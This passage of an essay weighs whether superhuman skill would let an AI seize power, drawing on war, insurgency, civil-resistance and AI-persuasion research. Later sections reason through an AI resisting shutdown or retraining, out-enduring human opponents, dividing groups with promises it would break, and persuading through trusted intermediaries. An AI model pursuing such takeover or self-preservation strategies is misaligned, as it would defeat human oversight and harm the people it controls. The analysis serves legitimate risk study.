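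Luuk describes authorisations as slowing superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is true relative to how long each agent would take without them. But they delayed the skilled agent by 41 units of time and the less skilled one by about 56. Even if only the skilled agent had needed authorisation, it would have finished in 51.5 units, well before the other agent's 90.3. The delay would not let a slower opponent overtake an AI, but it would give people longer to notice what the AI was doing, as long as the AI could not get round the rules.

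### What the model takes for granted

Part of the ceiling comes from how Luuk set up the model. The highest possible value of b is 1, so no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with a value of 0.1. When Luuk gave the weaker agent a value of 0.009 instead, the advantage in the digital setting rose from 8.6 to about 55. The model supports the claim that better selection has a limit, but it does not show how far people are from that limit, because nobody has measured b for a human research team or a general staff.

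The agents also all ended up with roughly the same gains, so more skill could only get them there sooner. In politics, though, a better strategist might reach an agreement that a worse one would never find. Luuk's best agent always takes the largest immediate gain, or the largest gain for the resources used, and never accepts a temporary loss for a better position later. Luuk argues that looking further ahead would not greatly reduce the number of tests needed. That may be true for reaching the same result, but the argument does not cover a planner that reaches a better one.

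The assumption that tests take a fixed time matters even more. Luuk calls it the model's strongest structural commitment, and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. Suppose a project needs nine tests in a row that take 100 days each, for a total of 900 days. If a team first spends 200 days developing a method that cuts each test to ten days, it will finish in 290 days. The first 200 days remain because the new method also needs testing. One experiment may also answer several questions, whereas each test in the model answers only one.

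Parallel trials can save time as well. A laboratory could finish nine independent 100-day tests in 100 days by running them together, but if each test depended on the result of the one before, they would take 900 days however many laboratories were available. Real projects usually fall between the two. Luuk accepts that running tests side by side gets more done, but stresses that many discoveries build on earlier ones. An AI with many copies could plan and interpret many trials at once, though it would still need the equipment and materials to run them.

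Simulation can replace some physical tests. An engineer can try thousands of wing shapes on a computer before building one, because the physics of airflow is well understood. Such work may get much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. But a simulation can only compute the consequences of what its makers put into it. If they have misjudged the opponent's resolve, simulating the war a million times will make the forecast more precise without correcting that mistake.

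People also act without waiting for proof. Luuk points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, and he counts the prediction as knowledge only from then on. A strategist does not always need that confirmation. The designers of the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima were so confident in their calculations and their tests of its parts that they never tested the complete weapon, though they did test the more complicated plutonium design before it was used. An AI with better theories might skip more tests than people would dare to, and would save time whenever it was right.

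Luuk's argument is weakest for purely digital work, as he acknowledges, because software can often be tested in seconds. It is much stronger where an actor must wait for a factory to be built, a disease to develop or an election to take place.

### Plans that need less prediction

A good plan may not require an accurate forecast far in advance if it leaves some choices until later. The Allied planners of the Normandy landings in 1944 could calculate the tides and moonlight months in advance, but they could not predict the weather. They chose a short period in early June when the tides and moon would be right, and General Dwight Eisenhower waited for the latest weather forecast before giving the final order. When forecasters expected a storm on 5 June, he postponed the landings by a day.

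Being able to correct mistakes can help more than predicting better. Suppose a plan has six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and the plan fails if any step fails. It would succeed 26 percent of the time. Better forecasting that raised each step's chance to 90 percent would raise the plan's chance to 53 percent. If each step stayed at 80 percent but the planner could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the plan's chance would be 78 percent.

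An AI that could watch events closely and respond within minutes might therefore gain a great deal even when its forecasts were no better than a person's. Similarly, expert pinball players cannot predict where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, so they try to keep it where the flippers can reach it.

A strategist does not always get a second attempt. Eisenhower could delay the landings by a day, but once the troops were ashore he could not take them back and start again. A failed attempt may also warn the opponent, who can then prepare for the next one. This would be a particular problem for an AI trying to take control in secret, because its first failure might reveal its aim.

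## Does the side that cares more still win?

A strategist that has lost the advantage of surprise can still try to wear its opponent down. Both sides then take losses until one gives up, and the side with more resolve may outlast an opponent with far more soldiers and money.

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000 men. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, France sent an expeditionary force that grew to nearly 200,000, and by 1954 it had lost. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack (1975) tried to explain this defeat and similar ones, including those in Algeria and Indonesia and the American defeat in Vietnam.

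### Limited stakes against survival

None of the rebels in these wars could invade the country they were fighting. They could not defeat France or the United States militarily, so they could win only if the government in Paris or Washington lost the political ability to continue. Meanwhile, foreign troops were already in the rebels' country. Mack concludes that the rebels were fighting a *total* war, with their survival at stake, while the stronger country was fighting a *limited* one.

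A country in a total war puts winning ahead of everything else, but in a limited war the generals have to compete for money and people with everyone else who wants something from the government. If the war drags on, it may require higher taxes and a draft, and the people who pay and serve see no threat that would justify either. Arguing over the war then uses up time and goodwill that the government needs for its other plans.

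At the peak of the Vietnam War, American troops in Vietnam made up about a quarter of one percent of the US population. The US government could have sent many more, but when its commanders asked for another 200,000 after the Tet Offensive, it turned down such a request for the first time.

Rebels in a war like this need to survive and keep doing damage, and they can do both while losing battles. In 1957, French troops broke the Algerian independence movement's network in Algiers, and the movement never regained the military initiative, but France still granted Algeria independence in 1962. In Indochina, the French lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, which by Mack's figures involved only 3 percent of their forces there. The defeat ended the war because the government in Paris could no longer persuade the country to send more troops.

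Better generals would have faced the same dilemma. Troops were easy to attack when they spread out to hold territory, but concentrating them left other places unguarded. Sending more soldiers eased this problem but weakened political support at home, and withdrawing some did the reverse. Mack accepts that generals made mistakes, but he attributes the loss of political support to the structure of the conflict. If he is right, a better plan for the same war would not have prevented that loss.

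In his account of Algeria, skill could have mattered more than that conclusion suggests. Early French repression turned a small rebellion into a mass movement. France then offered to meet some of the rebels' demands, but by then the demands had grown and the offers were too small. A better strategist might have made the same offers while they were still enough. The weaker side's resolve can therefore depend partly on how the stronger side has treated it.

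### Measuring resolve before the result

A side's greater determination can't explain its victory if the victory is the only evidence of that determination. Baldwin saw the same problem in blaming failures on a lack of will. Mack avoids it by working out the stakes in advance from who can invade whom.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that this is a poor guide to how much a strong state cares. Britain went to war with two tiny South African republics in 1899 because it believed its empire depended on India and the sea route to India depended on the Cape. The United States came to see South Vietnam as a test of its credibility, and in his view it limited the war because it feared China, not because it cared little about the result. He adds that Mack's theory cannot explain why some lopsided wars end quickly, or why weak states have won more of them over time even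 though the gap in power stayed just as large.

Determined peoples do not always win either. A reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) quotes the political scientist Gil Merom, who asks whether the Algerians, the Palestinians and others who drove out foreign powers were really more motivated than the Tibetans or the Kurds.

These are good objections to the claim that the side with more resolve will win, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that a strong state with limited stakes is politically vulnerable in a long war. Arreguín-Toft himself accepts that domestic opposition eventually drove the United States out of Vietnam.

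### What democracies refuse to do

Merom looks for the explanation in the politics of the stronger side. According to Arreguín-Toft's (2005) review of his book *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, Merom argues that democracies lose these wars because their citizens will not accept the casualties that victory would require, including those their own soldiers would inflict.

According to the French Ministry of Defence, the argument has three parts. The first is that brutality is the most effective way to defeat an insurgency and takes the fewest resources. The second is that intellectuals in a democracy mobilise against violence they consider immoral. The third is that the government carries on anyway and begins to use some of its coercive methods against opponents at home. The first part is the most doubtful, since Dell and Querubin found that American bombing in Vietnam increased insurgent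 activity.

Citizens can restrain a government only if it needs something from them. Merom calls this need *instrumental dependence*. Crooked Timber's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2004) points out that a very small war creates hardly any such dependence. The United States could invade Grenada in 1983 with spare professional troops and no special funding. Such operations also usually end before opposition has time to form.

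Democracy does not seem to be a handicap in war generally. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies were more likely than other states to win wars fought since 1815. Their main explanation is that elected leaders risk losing office if they lose a war, so they start one only when they are very confident of winning. The record therefore reflects how well democracies choose their wars, so Merom could still be right about the ones they misjudge.

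Dictatorships can lose support for a war too. Portugal's government allowed no open opposition while it fought independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. But younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community, which they could not have while the wars continued, and thousands of Portuguese emigrated. In 1974 army officers overthrew the government, and its successor stopped claiming that the colonies must remain part of Portugal. The Soviet Union, by contrast, crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mack thinks it had more at stake there than most outside powers do, and it won before its losses could build up.

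A democracy may also drop its scruples when it is fighting for survival. Mack contrasts the protests against American bombing in Vietnam with the British response to the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he says caused no moral outrage. A few British politicians and churchmen did object, but they had little effect on policy.

A country that refuses to use more violence is limiting itself, but the limit is structural for any general or superhuman planner that has to obey the country's parliament.

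### Aims that force alone can achieve

How much resolve matters may depend on what the stronger side wants. Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) builds its theory on this idea, separating aims that brute force can achieve from aims that require the other side's compliance. The University of Georgia's *Power play* gives her example of Iraq. Coalition forces could drive Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrow him in 2003 without his cooperation, but ending the sectarian violence that followed and building support for a new government depended on what Iraqis chose to do.

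In a study published in 2008, Sullivan compared the two kinds of aim in military interventions by major powers. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarises the results:

| The intervening power's main aim | Average length | Aim achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Could be achieved by brute force | 15 months | 75% of cases |
| Depended on the target's compliance | 36 months | Less than 50% of cases |

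The interventions that needed compliance failed at least twice as often as those that did not, and lasted more than twice as long. This fits Mack's argument, because a longer war gives opposition at home more time to grow. But governments may have sought compliance mostly where any intervention would have been difficult, so the aim itself may explain only part of the difference. A success can also lead to a harder task, as it did in Iraq in 2003.

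Sullivan's theory also suggests why strong states get into these wars. A government can count an enemy's tanks before a war, but it cannot observe how much the enemy will endure. The more the result depends on endurance, the more likely the government is to underestimate what winning will require. A government that forecast better would avoid more of these wars, but it still would not get the other side to comply.

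### Were the strategies badly matched?

If Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is right, many of these defeats depended on skill. He argues that strong states lose when they use the wrong kind of strategy for their opponent. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare or the bombing of cities, tries to break the enemy's will. If both sides use the same kind, the stronger one can make full use of its advantage and should win quickly. If they use different kinds, the war drags on and support at home runs out. He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least five times the power of the other, measured by population and armed forces. The strong side won 76 percent of the wars with matching strategies, and the weak side won 63 percent of the others. The matched wars lasted 2.69 years on average, and the mismatched ones 4.86.

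However, his figures imply that only about 22 of 170 wars were mismatched. The weak side won about 14 of those and about 36 of the other 148. If the strong side had always matched its opponent's strategy and won at the usual rate for matched wars, the weak side would have won about 41 wars instead of about 50. Bad matching would then account for fewer than one in five of the strong side's defeats.

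Even that estimate may be too high. Arreguín-Toft notes that the correlation in his data cannot prove that the mismatch caused the defeats. The way he classified wars may also have strengthened the correlation. He counted a bombing campaign as indirect if the attacker kept bombing, and accepted civilian deaths, after its own assessments cast serious doubt on whether the bombing was working. He therefore classed some campaigns as mismatched partly because they were failing.

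A commander cannot always switch to a strategy that better matches the enemy's, either. The American army had trained and equipped itself for a tank war in Europe, and changing that would have taken years. In South Vietnam, some US Marines lived in villages and patrolled the surrounding area with local volunteers. Arreguín-Toft considers this militarily effective but slow. He concludes that a government using such methods must prepare its public for a long war, so even his solution requires resolve.

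### How far skill can make up for weaker resolve

An invented war shows how skill and resolve combine. Suppose country A will quit after 60,000 deaths and country B after 1.2 million. The *exchange ratio* is the number of people B loses for each one that A loses. B will quit first only if:

exchange ratio > 1,200,000 ÷ 60,000 = 20

| Exchange ratio | A's deaths at the end | B's deaths at the end | Who quits |
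|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 60,000 | 600,000 | A |
| 19 to 1 | 60,000 | 1,140,000 | A |
| 40 to 1 | 30,000 | 1,200,000 | B |

B is willing to bear 20 times as many deaths as A, but A can still win if its army is skilled enough to inflict more than 20 deaths for each one it suffers. If A raises that ratio from 10 to 40, it wins instead of losing and halves its own deaths. If A raises it only from 10 to 19, it still loses and suffers as many deaths as before, although nearly twice as many people die on the other side. Commanders who watched only the ratio in the second case would see steady progress until their government gave up.

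The calculation assumes that the fighting continues until one side reaches its limit, but B may be able to slow it down. Suppose B's soldiers avoid battle so well that only 100,000 of them die each year, and A's voters will support the war for only eight years. At 40 to 1, A will have lost 20,000 people when it goes home, and B will still be 400,000 deaths short of its limit. To win, A would have to force more battles or fight for another four years.

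Both limits can also change during the war. Arreguín-Toft cites the historian Stanley Karnow, who found that American bombing led many North Vietnamese who disliked communism to join the resistance. If A's attacks raise B's limit from 1.2 million to 2.4 million, A will need an exchange ratio above 40.

A also does not know B's limit in advance. American strategists in the Vietnam War assumed that the North would stop supporting the southern insurgents after a certain number of casualties. According to Arreguín-Toft, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded in 1967 that reaching that point, if it existed, would have meant virtual genocide.

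If B will never yield, A cannot coerce it at any exchange ratio, but A could still win by brute force. Suppose B has two million people able to fight and cannot replace them. At 40 to 1, A could kill them all and lose 50,000 of its own people, which is within its limit. A would then hold the territory, but it would not have made anyone in B do what it wanted. Most governments would refuse to do this, and the refusal would be a self-imposed limit.

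### An AI's stakes and patience

An AI seeking control might not have the weaknesses that made strong states quit. If people would shut it down or retrain it after a defeat, and it wanted to prevent that, it would have as much at stake as Mack's rebels. If nearly everything it wanted depended on gaining control, it would have no competing uses for its resources. It would also have no voters to tire of the war and remove it from office, and no conscripts to desert.

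An AI might also lose machines where a country would lose people. Suppose that A, in the invented war, is an AI that will quit only after losing 600,000 machines. The exchange ratio it needs falls from 20 to 1 to 2 to 1. At 10 to 1, where the human government gave up, the AI would win without a better strategy. If the AI also had no deadline, B could not save itself by avoiding battle, because at 100,000 deaths a year it would still reach its limit after 12 years.

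Even a mediocre strategist with these aims and this makeup would escape the same limit, so superhuman skill isn't required. Nor would skill be enough for a brilliant strategist that answered to an impatient public. Anyone who expects resolve to protect people from an AI is therefore assuming something about what the AI wants and what losses it can tolerate.

That assumption might be true. An AI might care little about its own survival, or want only a limited amount of something and accept a bargain for it. It might place a high value on finishing soon. Developers might also have given it a strong aversion to killing people, in which case its restraint would resemble that of Merom's democracies, although no citizens would enforce it.

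An AI that needed people to supply electricity, chips or repairs would have its own form of instrumental dependence, because those people could stop supplying them. Outsiders can apply this kind of pressure even to a government whose own public isn't protesting. The United States forced the Dutch to settle with Indonesian nationalists by threatening to cut off reconstruction aid to the Netherlands. An AI that worked through a human government would also depend on that government's voters and soldiers, and might lose control if they lost patience.

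High stakes do not guarantee victory for the stronger side, either. Mack treated European settlers in the colonies as a special case because they could not give up the war without losing their position, and he expected them to fight harder than their home governments. White settlers in Rhodesia broke away from Britain in 1965 and fought for years with better weapons than the guerrillas had, but majority rule still came in 1980. An AI with nowhere to withdraw to would resemble those settlers more than it would resemble France in Indochina.

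### When people recognise the threat

People might care as much as the AI did. If they understood that they were fighting for survival, both sides would be in a total war, and the AI would no longer have more at stake. People might then accept losses, taxes and restrictions that they would reject in a limited war. During the Second World War, Britain's parties suspended elections and formed a coalition government. Mack cites the sociologist Lewis Coser's finding that the Nazi attack made British society more united.

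Equal resolve would not give people equal strength. In the invented war, a population that would never yield could not be coerced, but it could still lose to brute force. Its resolve would protect it best against an AI that needed its cooperation.

An outside threat does not always unite people. France faced the same enemy as Britain, but its government could not overcome the country's existing divisions. According to Mack, people unite only if they believe their society is worth preserving, see the threat as aimed at all of them, and think resistance has a chance. In occupied Europe, most people thought surrender was the better option until Germany began to lose. Communists often led the resistance after Germany attacked the Soviet Union, because for them surrender meant death.

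The rebels Mack studied could hardly overlook the threat, because foreign soldiers were in their streets. An AI might instead gain influence by providing services that people wanted, and each step might seem too small to fight over. The Tlaxcalans had months to observe Cortés and still did not foresee what the Spaniards would do to them. If people recognised the danger only when they already depended on the AI, they might have the will to resist but few means left.

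Even people who recognised the danger could disagree about what to do. Occupation harms some groups much more than others, as Mack notes, and those who expect to be safe have less reason to fight. In Malaya, a deep division between the Chinese insurgents and the Malays prevented a common front against the British. An AI could encourage such divisions by offering some groups good terms, and those groups would need to believe it only until it had defeated the others. But breaking a promise to one group would warn the rest, and its later offers might then unite them against it.

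## Can a better strategist win obedience?

After winning a war, the victor still has to govern the population, and governing depends on people's compliance. In Sullivan's study, strong states failed most often when their aims required compliance. Weisiger points out that the United States had plenty of military strength in Iraq and Afghanistan but still could not impose the form of government it wanted. He expects the same political limits to remain even if an AGI wins the battles.

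### Why rulers depend on other people

The American political scientist Gene Sharp argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that rulers get all their power from the society they govern. He lists six sources of that power: legitimacy, the number of people who obey, those people's skills, their habits and beliefs, material resources, and the ability to punish. Even punishment requires police officers to make arrests and clerks to keep records, and rulers need more of this help the more closely they want to control people.

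Sharp accepts that loyal police can punish everyone else. But punishment restores obedience only if people fear it enough to give in, and soldiers regularly hold their ground under fire. Sharp writes that the rulers "become simply ordinary people" if enough people refuse to cooperate for long enough.

Refusing takes organisation. Sharp thinks a society can resist if it has strong independent bodies, such as unions, churches and local governments. Where a ruler has weakened them, he can deal with his subjects one at a time. Suppose a ruler can punish 1,000 strikers a day, picked at random, and each worker will strike only if the daily risk is below 5 percent. The risk to each striker is:

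risk = 1,000 ÷ number of strikers

The risk is 20 percent with 5,000 strikers, and the strike collapses, but with 50,000 the risk falls to 2 percent and the strike continues. The turning point is 20,000 strikers. The same workers with the same grievances may therefore obey or rebel, depending on how many others they expect to join. A skilled ruler would try to keep them from learning how many others are willing to strike.

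Workers who give up a strike like this go back to work without believing that the ruler has a right to command them. Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, describes Sharp's account as a consent theory, but Sharp also counts obedience out of fear as cooperation. In that broad sense, rulers need cooperation almost by definition. Sharp also claims that rulers need more than grudging, outward compliance, and evidence could refute that claim.

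### When people refuse to cooperate

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. It counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, and the violent ones 26 percent.

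Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation is that violence against unarmed people often backfires. It brings more people onto the streets, and it may lead soldiers and officials to stop obeying. Soldiers also take less of a risk by siding with a movement that isn't trying to kill them. In the data, nonviolent campaigns had about 46 times the odds of success when the security forces defected on a large scale. That estimate rests on only 94 campaigns, and it doesn't establish that the defections caused the success, because soldiers may desert a government when they can see that it is about to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth also predicted that nonviolent methods would make defections more likely, but they found no statistically significant effect.

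One of their cases is East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the population had died. The resistance later turned to protest. In 1991 Indonesian troops shot more than 200 people in a funeral procession, and a British filmmaker's footage of the shooting caused outrage abroad. President Suharto fell in 1998, and his successor allowed a referendum in which almost 80 percent of voters chose independence. More than twenty years of occupation had evidently not made most Timorese accept Indonesian rule, but they lived under it throughout and got their vote only after the government in Jakarta had changed.

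### Problems with the count

Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their list may over-represent successful campaigns, because a nonviolent campaign that the police crush in its first week may leave no record. If 53 of 100 recorded campaigns succeeded and another 50 failed unrecorded, the true success rate would be 35 percent. Small armed rebellions are also missing, since the main source for violent campaigns included only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns could therefore be wrong in either direction.

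Classifying campaigns as nonviolent is also difficult. Abbs and Gleditsch (2020) note that riots are common during otherwise peaceful campaigns and that researchers have tended to ignore them. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), puts campaigns with riots or violent self-defence into separate categories and adds cases from the nineteenth century. He found that the remaining nonviolent campaigns succeeded 48 percent of the time and that campaigns with some unarmed or reactive violence succeeded more often.

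Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021) reply in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* that he classed a campaign in Madagascar as unarmed violence although only 2 percent of its 147 recorded events involved stone-throwing. They add that a large movement is more likely both to win and to include a riot that journalists report, so the riot may have contributed nothing to the victory.

Onken and colleagues also raise a problem that Anisin did not, which is that movements choose their methods. A movement with mass support can fill the streets, while one with little support may take up arms because it has no better option. Nonviolent campaigns would then win more often partly because they were already more popular. If so, the gap between 53 and 26 percent greatly overstates what an unpopular armed group would gain by putting down its weapons. This problem does not undermine Sharp's basic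 point, because unarmed movements have still brought down many governments that had armies.

### Have rulers learned?

They now do so less often. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, updated the figures using 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019:

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 (original study) | 53% | 26% |
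| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

In the 1990s, as many as 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* estimates that governments have defeated about 90 percent of movements demanding democracy since 2010.

Rulers may have learned from one another's mistakes. Chenoweth describes governments that infiltrate movements, divide them, and provoke them into violence before they have built broad support. Chenoweth wrote in a 2022 article that these strategies had become standardised over about 15 years. According to the Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, autocrats have also learned to exploit movements' reliance on street protests and digital organising.

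In 2020, though, Chenoweth put most of the blame on the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010, and movements relied too heavily on demonstrations and too little on strikes, which disrupt a government more. But better repression could explain more of the fall in participation than Chenoweth allows, because a ruler who has learned to divide movements and frighten off recruits will face smaller ones.

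If rulers' learning explains even part of the decline, earlier governments lost some obedience because they lacked skill. Human rulers took decades to learn from one another. A superhuman strategist could study every recorded uprising before facing its first, but a movement with an equally good adviser could study the same record.

### Can coercion replace consent?

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) provides some of the best evidence against Sharp's claim about grudging compliance. Liberman examined what conquerors gained from occupying industrial societies, including the Nazi occupation of western Europe, the French occupation of the Ruhr and the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe. He concludes that a ruthless conqueror can profit from occupying such societies. Industry gives an occupier more to take and makes people easier to coerce. Workers in cities depend on wages and food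 supplies, and an occupier that controls the banks, railways and police can cut off both.

From 1940 France paid Germany 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", far more than the occupying army cost. French officials went on collecting taxes, and French factories filled German orders. In 1942 Germany had only a few thousand German police in France and relied on about 100,000 French police. Sharp was right that the occupiers needed French help, but fear, wages and the belief that Germany had won were enough to get a great deal of it.

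Organised refusal did not stop the French in the Ruhr either. France and Belgium occupied this German industrial region in January 1923 to collect reparations for the First World War. Miners and railway workers refused to work for the occupiers, and the German government printed money to support the workers. France brought in its own railway staff, the mark collapsed, and the German government called off the resistance in September.

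Liberman's evidence is mostly about extracting coal, goods and money, which an occupier can count. It is harder to force people to volunteer information or use good judgment on the occupier's behalf, because they can hold back without anyone noticing. Coercion also works only while the fear lasts. French resistance grew as Germany began to lose the war. The Soviet Union controlled eastern Europe for over forty years, but the communist governments there fell within months in 1989, once it was clear that Moscow would not send troops to save them.

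### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

An occupier that cannot tell rebels from other villagers may attack whole villages. Two careful studies of this kind of violence reached opposite results.

Jason Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Russian gunners often fired at random to harass the population, and some of them were drunk, so chance strongly influenced which villages they hit. Lyall paired shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled and compared insurgent attacks before and after the shelling. Attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

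*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, 2011) used American ratings of who controlled each South Vietnamese hamlet in 1969 to study the effect of bombing. Bombers tended to attack places where the Viet Cong was already strong, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers allowed for this with several methods, including matching similar hamlets, and all of them showed that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong. This agrees with what Dell and Querubin found using a different method.

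Both results could be correct, because Lyall counted attacks while Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas measured control. A village may have few attacks because its people are afraid, because the insurgents have left, or because the insurgents control it so firmly that they have nobody to attack there. The wars also differed, since the Viet Cong could offer bombed villagers a rival administration, and Chechen rebels under heavy Russian occupation had much less to offer.

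Lyall's result therefore shows that terror can reduce violence for a time, but not that the villagers began to obey Moscow. In *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), he compared Russian sweeps of Chechen villages with sweeps by Chechens who had sided with Moscow. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 percent more after the Chechen sweeps, so coercion worked better when some of the population helped with it. Lyall credits local knowledge, which let the Chechen forces identify the rebels and work out whom to threaten.

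### Can an AI talk people round?

An AI that could persuade people to obey willingly would have less need to coerce them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with almost 7,000 participants, that tested several leading AI models against human persuaders. The researchers, mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, first published the results in June.

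In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AI moved it.

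| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and looking at what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

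The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its average reply was 294 words long and began in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

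The experiments show that the AI could argue as well as the best debaters and deliver far more arguments in the same time, but not that it understood people better than they did. Arguing that well and that fast is still an advantage, particularly as an AI can hold thousands of such conversations at once, but a rival with a similar AI would have it too.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the comparison group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

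Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on a new donation decision.

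An AI could also talk to the same people again. If the effect on opinion faded at a steady rate over ten months, it would shrink by about 17 percent a month, so a monthly conversation that restored it to 12.9 points would keep it above 10. But opinions may drift back fastest in the first few weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether a tenth conversation works as well as the first.

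### Acting against one's own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments on policy do not test this prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy and may even benefit if the arguments are good.

The donation experiment comes closer, since participants gave up money. But they gave up less than £1, which they had only just received, and many may have been glad to help a children's charity. A proper test would ask people to do something they would clearly regret, such as handing over savings they needed, but researchers could not ethically run it.

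These experiments therefore do not refute the prediction, but they weaken one reason for believing it. If trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, a machine should not have beaten world-class debaters on topics the debaters had chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the limit is much lower for persuading people to act against their self-interest than for changing their opinions, and the experiments would not contradict them.

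### Would suspicion protect people?

Weisiger doubts that any wording, however perfect, could make soldiers, officials or citizens act against their core interests. He also expects AI propaganda to backfire. If people in an occupied country believed that any message favouring the occupier came from the occupier's AI, they would reject the message and resist harder. A more persuasive AI might make this worse, because people would have more reason to distrust whatever it wrote.

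For this to happen, people have to know or suspect where a message comes from. In the experiments, they often couldn't easily tell even whether it was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But an AI label is a much milder warning than knowing that an enemy's AI is writing to you, so Weisiger could still be right about occupations.

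An AI that tried to pass as a person would lose part of its advantage. Participants found the AI more human-like when it was slowed down, but then it only matched the coached debaters. Matching them might still be enough, since no government has a million elite debaters.

An AI could also influence people through someone they already trust. All the persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead may not extend to friends or doctors. If the AI could convince the trusted person first, it would not have to compete with them. A village leader who sincerely repeated its arguments would not arouse the suspicion that Weisiger describes. But the AI would then depend on the leader, who could change sides or demand more in return for helping, much as Saigon used its weakness to get what it wanted from Washington.

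Suspicion may also damage resistance. Weisiger notes that propaganda can make people sceptical of genuine messages. Strikers need to believe that the call to strike comes from their union and that others will join. If they suspect that a machine forged every message, they may resent the occupier more than ever and still fail to act together.

### From opinion to lasting obedience

A participant who privately moved 13 points up a scale minutes after a conversation had not agreed to obey anyone. Obedience means acting on an instruction, often repeatedly and at some personal sacrifice, while friends and rivals argue for refusing. A tax official who privately supports the new government may still stay home if his colleagues do.

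Small changes of opinion can still decide whether people obey. In the invented strike, 25,000 workers would be enough to keep it going, because each would face a risk of only 4 percent. If an AI persuaded 6,000 of them to stay at work, the risk to the other 19,000 would rise above 5 percent, and they would give up even though their own opinions had not changed. Persuasion and threats together could therefore end a strike that neither would end alone. Similarly, if a few thousand hesitant workers joined the strike, the risk to each striker would fall.

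Under most governments, people pay taxes and stop at red lights out of habit and because they think the government has a right to ask, so it doesn't have to persuade them each time. Patel thinks most power rests on this kind of authority. An AI might earn it by keeping services running and settling disputes fairly, and great skill would help it do both. But people who grant authority in return for good government can take it back when the government turns bad. The AI could not openly use their obedience for aims they would hate, at least while it needed them to carry out its orders.

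## What if an AI does not need people to obey?

Legitimacy limits rulers only while they need people. Merom's idea of instrumental dependence and Sharp's theory of power both assume that people do society's work. If machines did that work, a strike would not hurt an AI, and the AI would not need tax officials to believe it had a right to command them.

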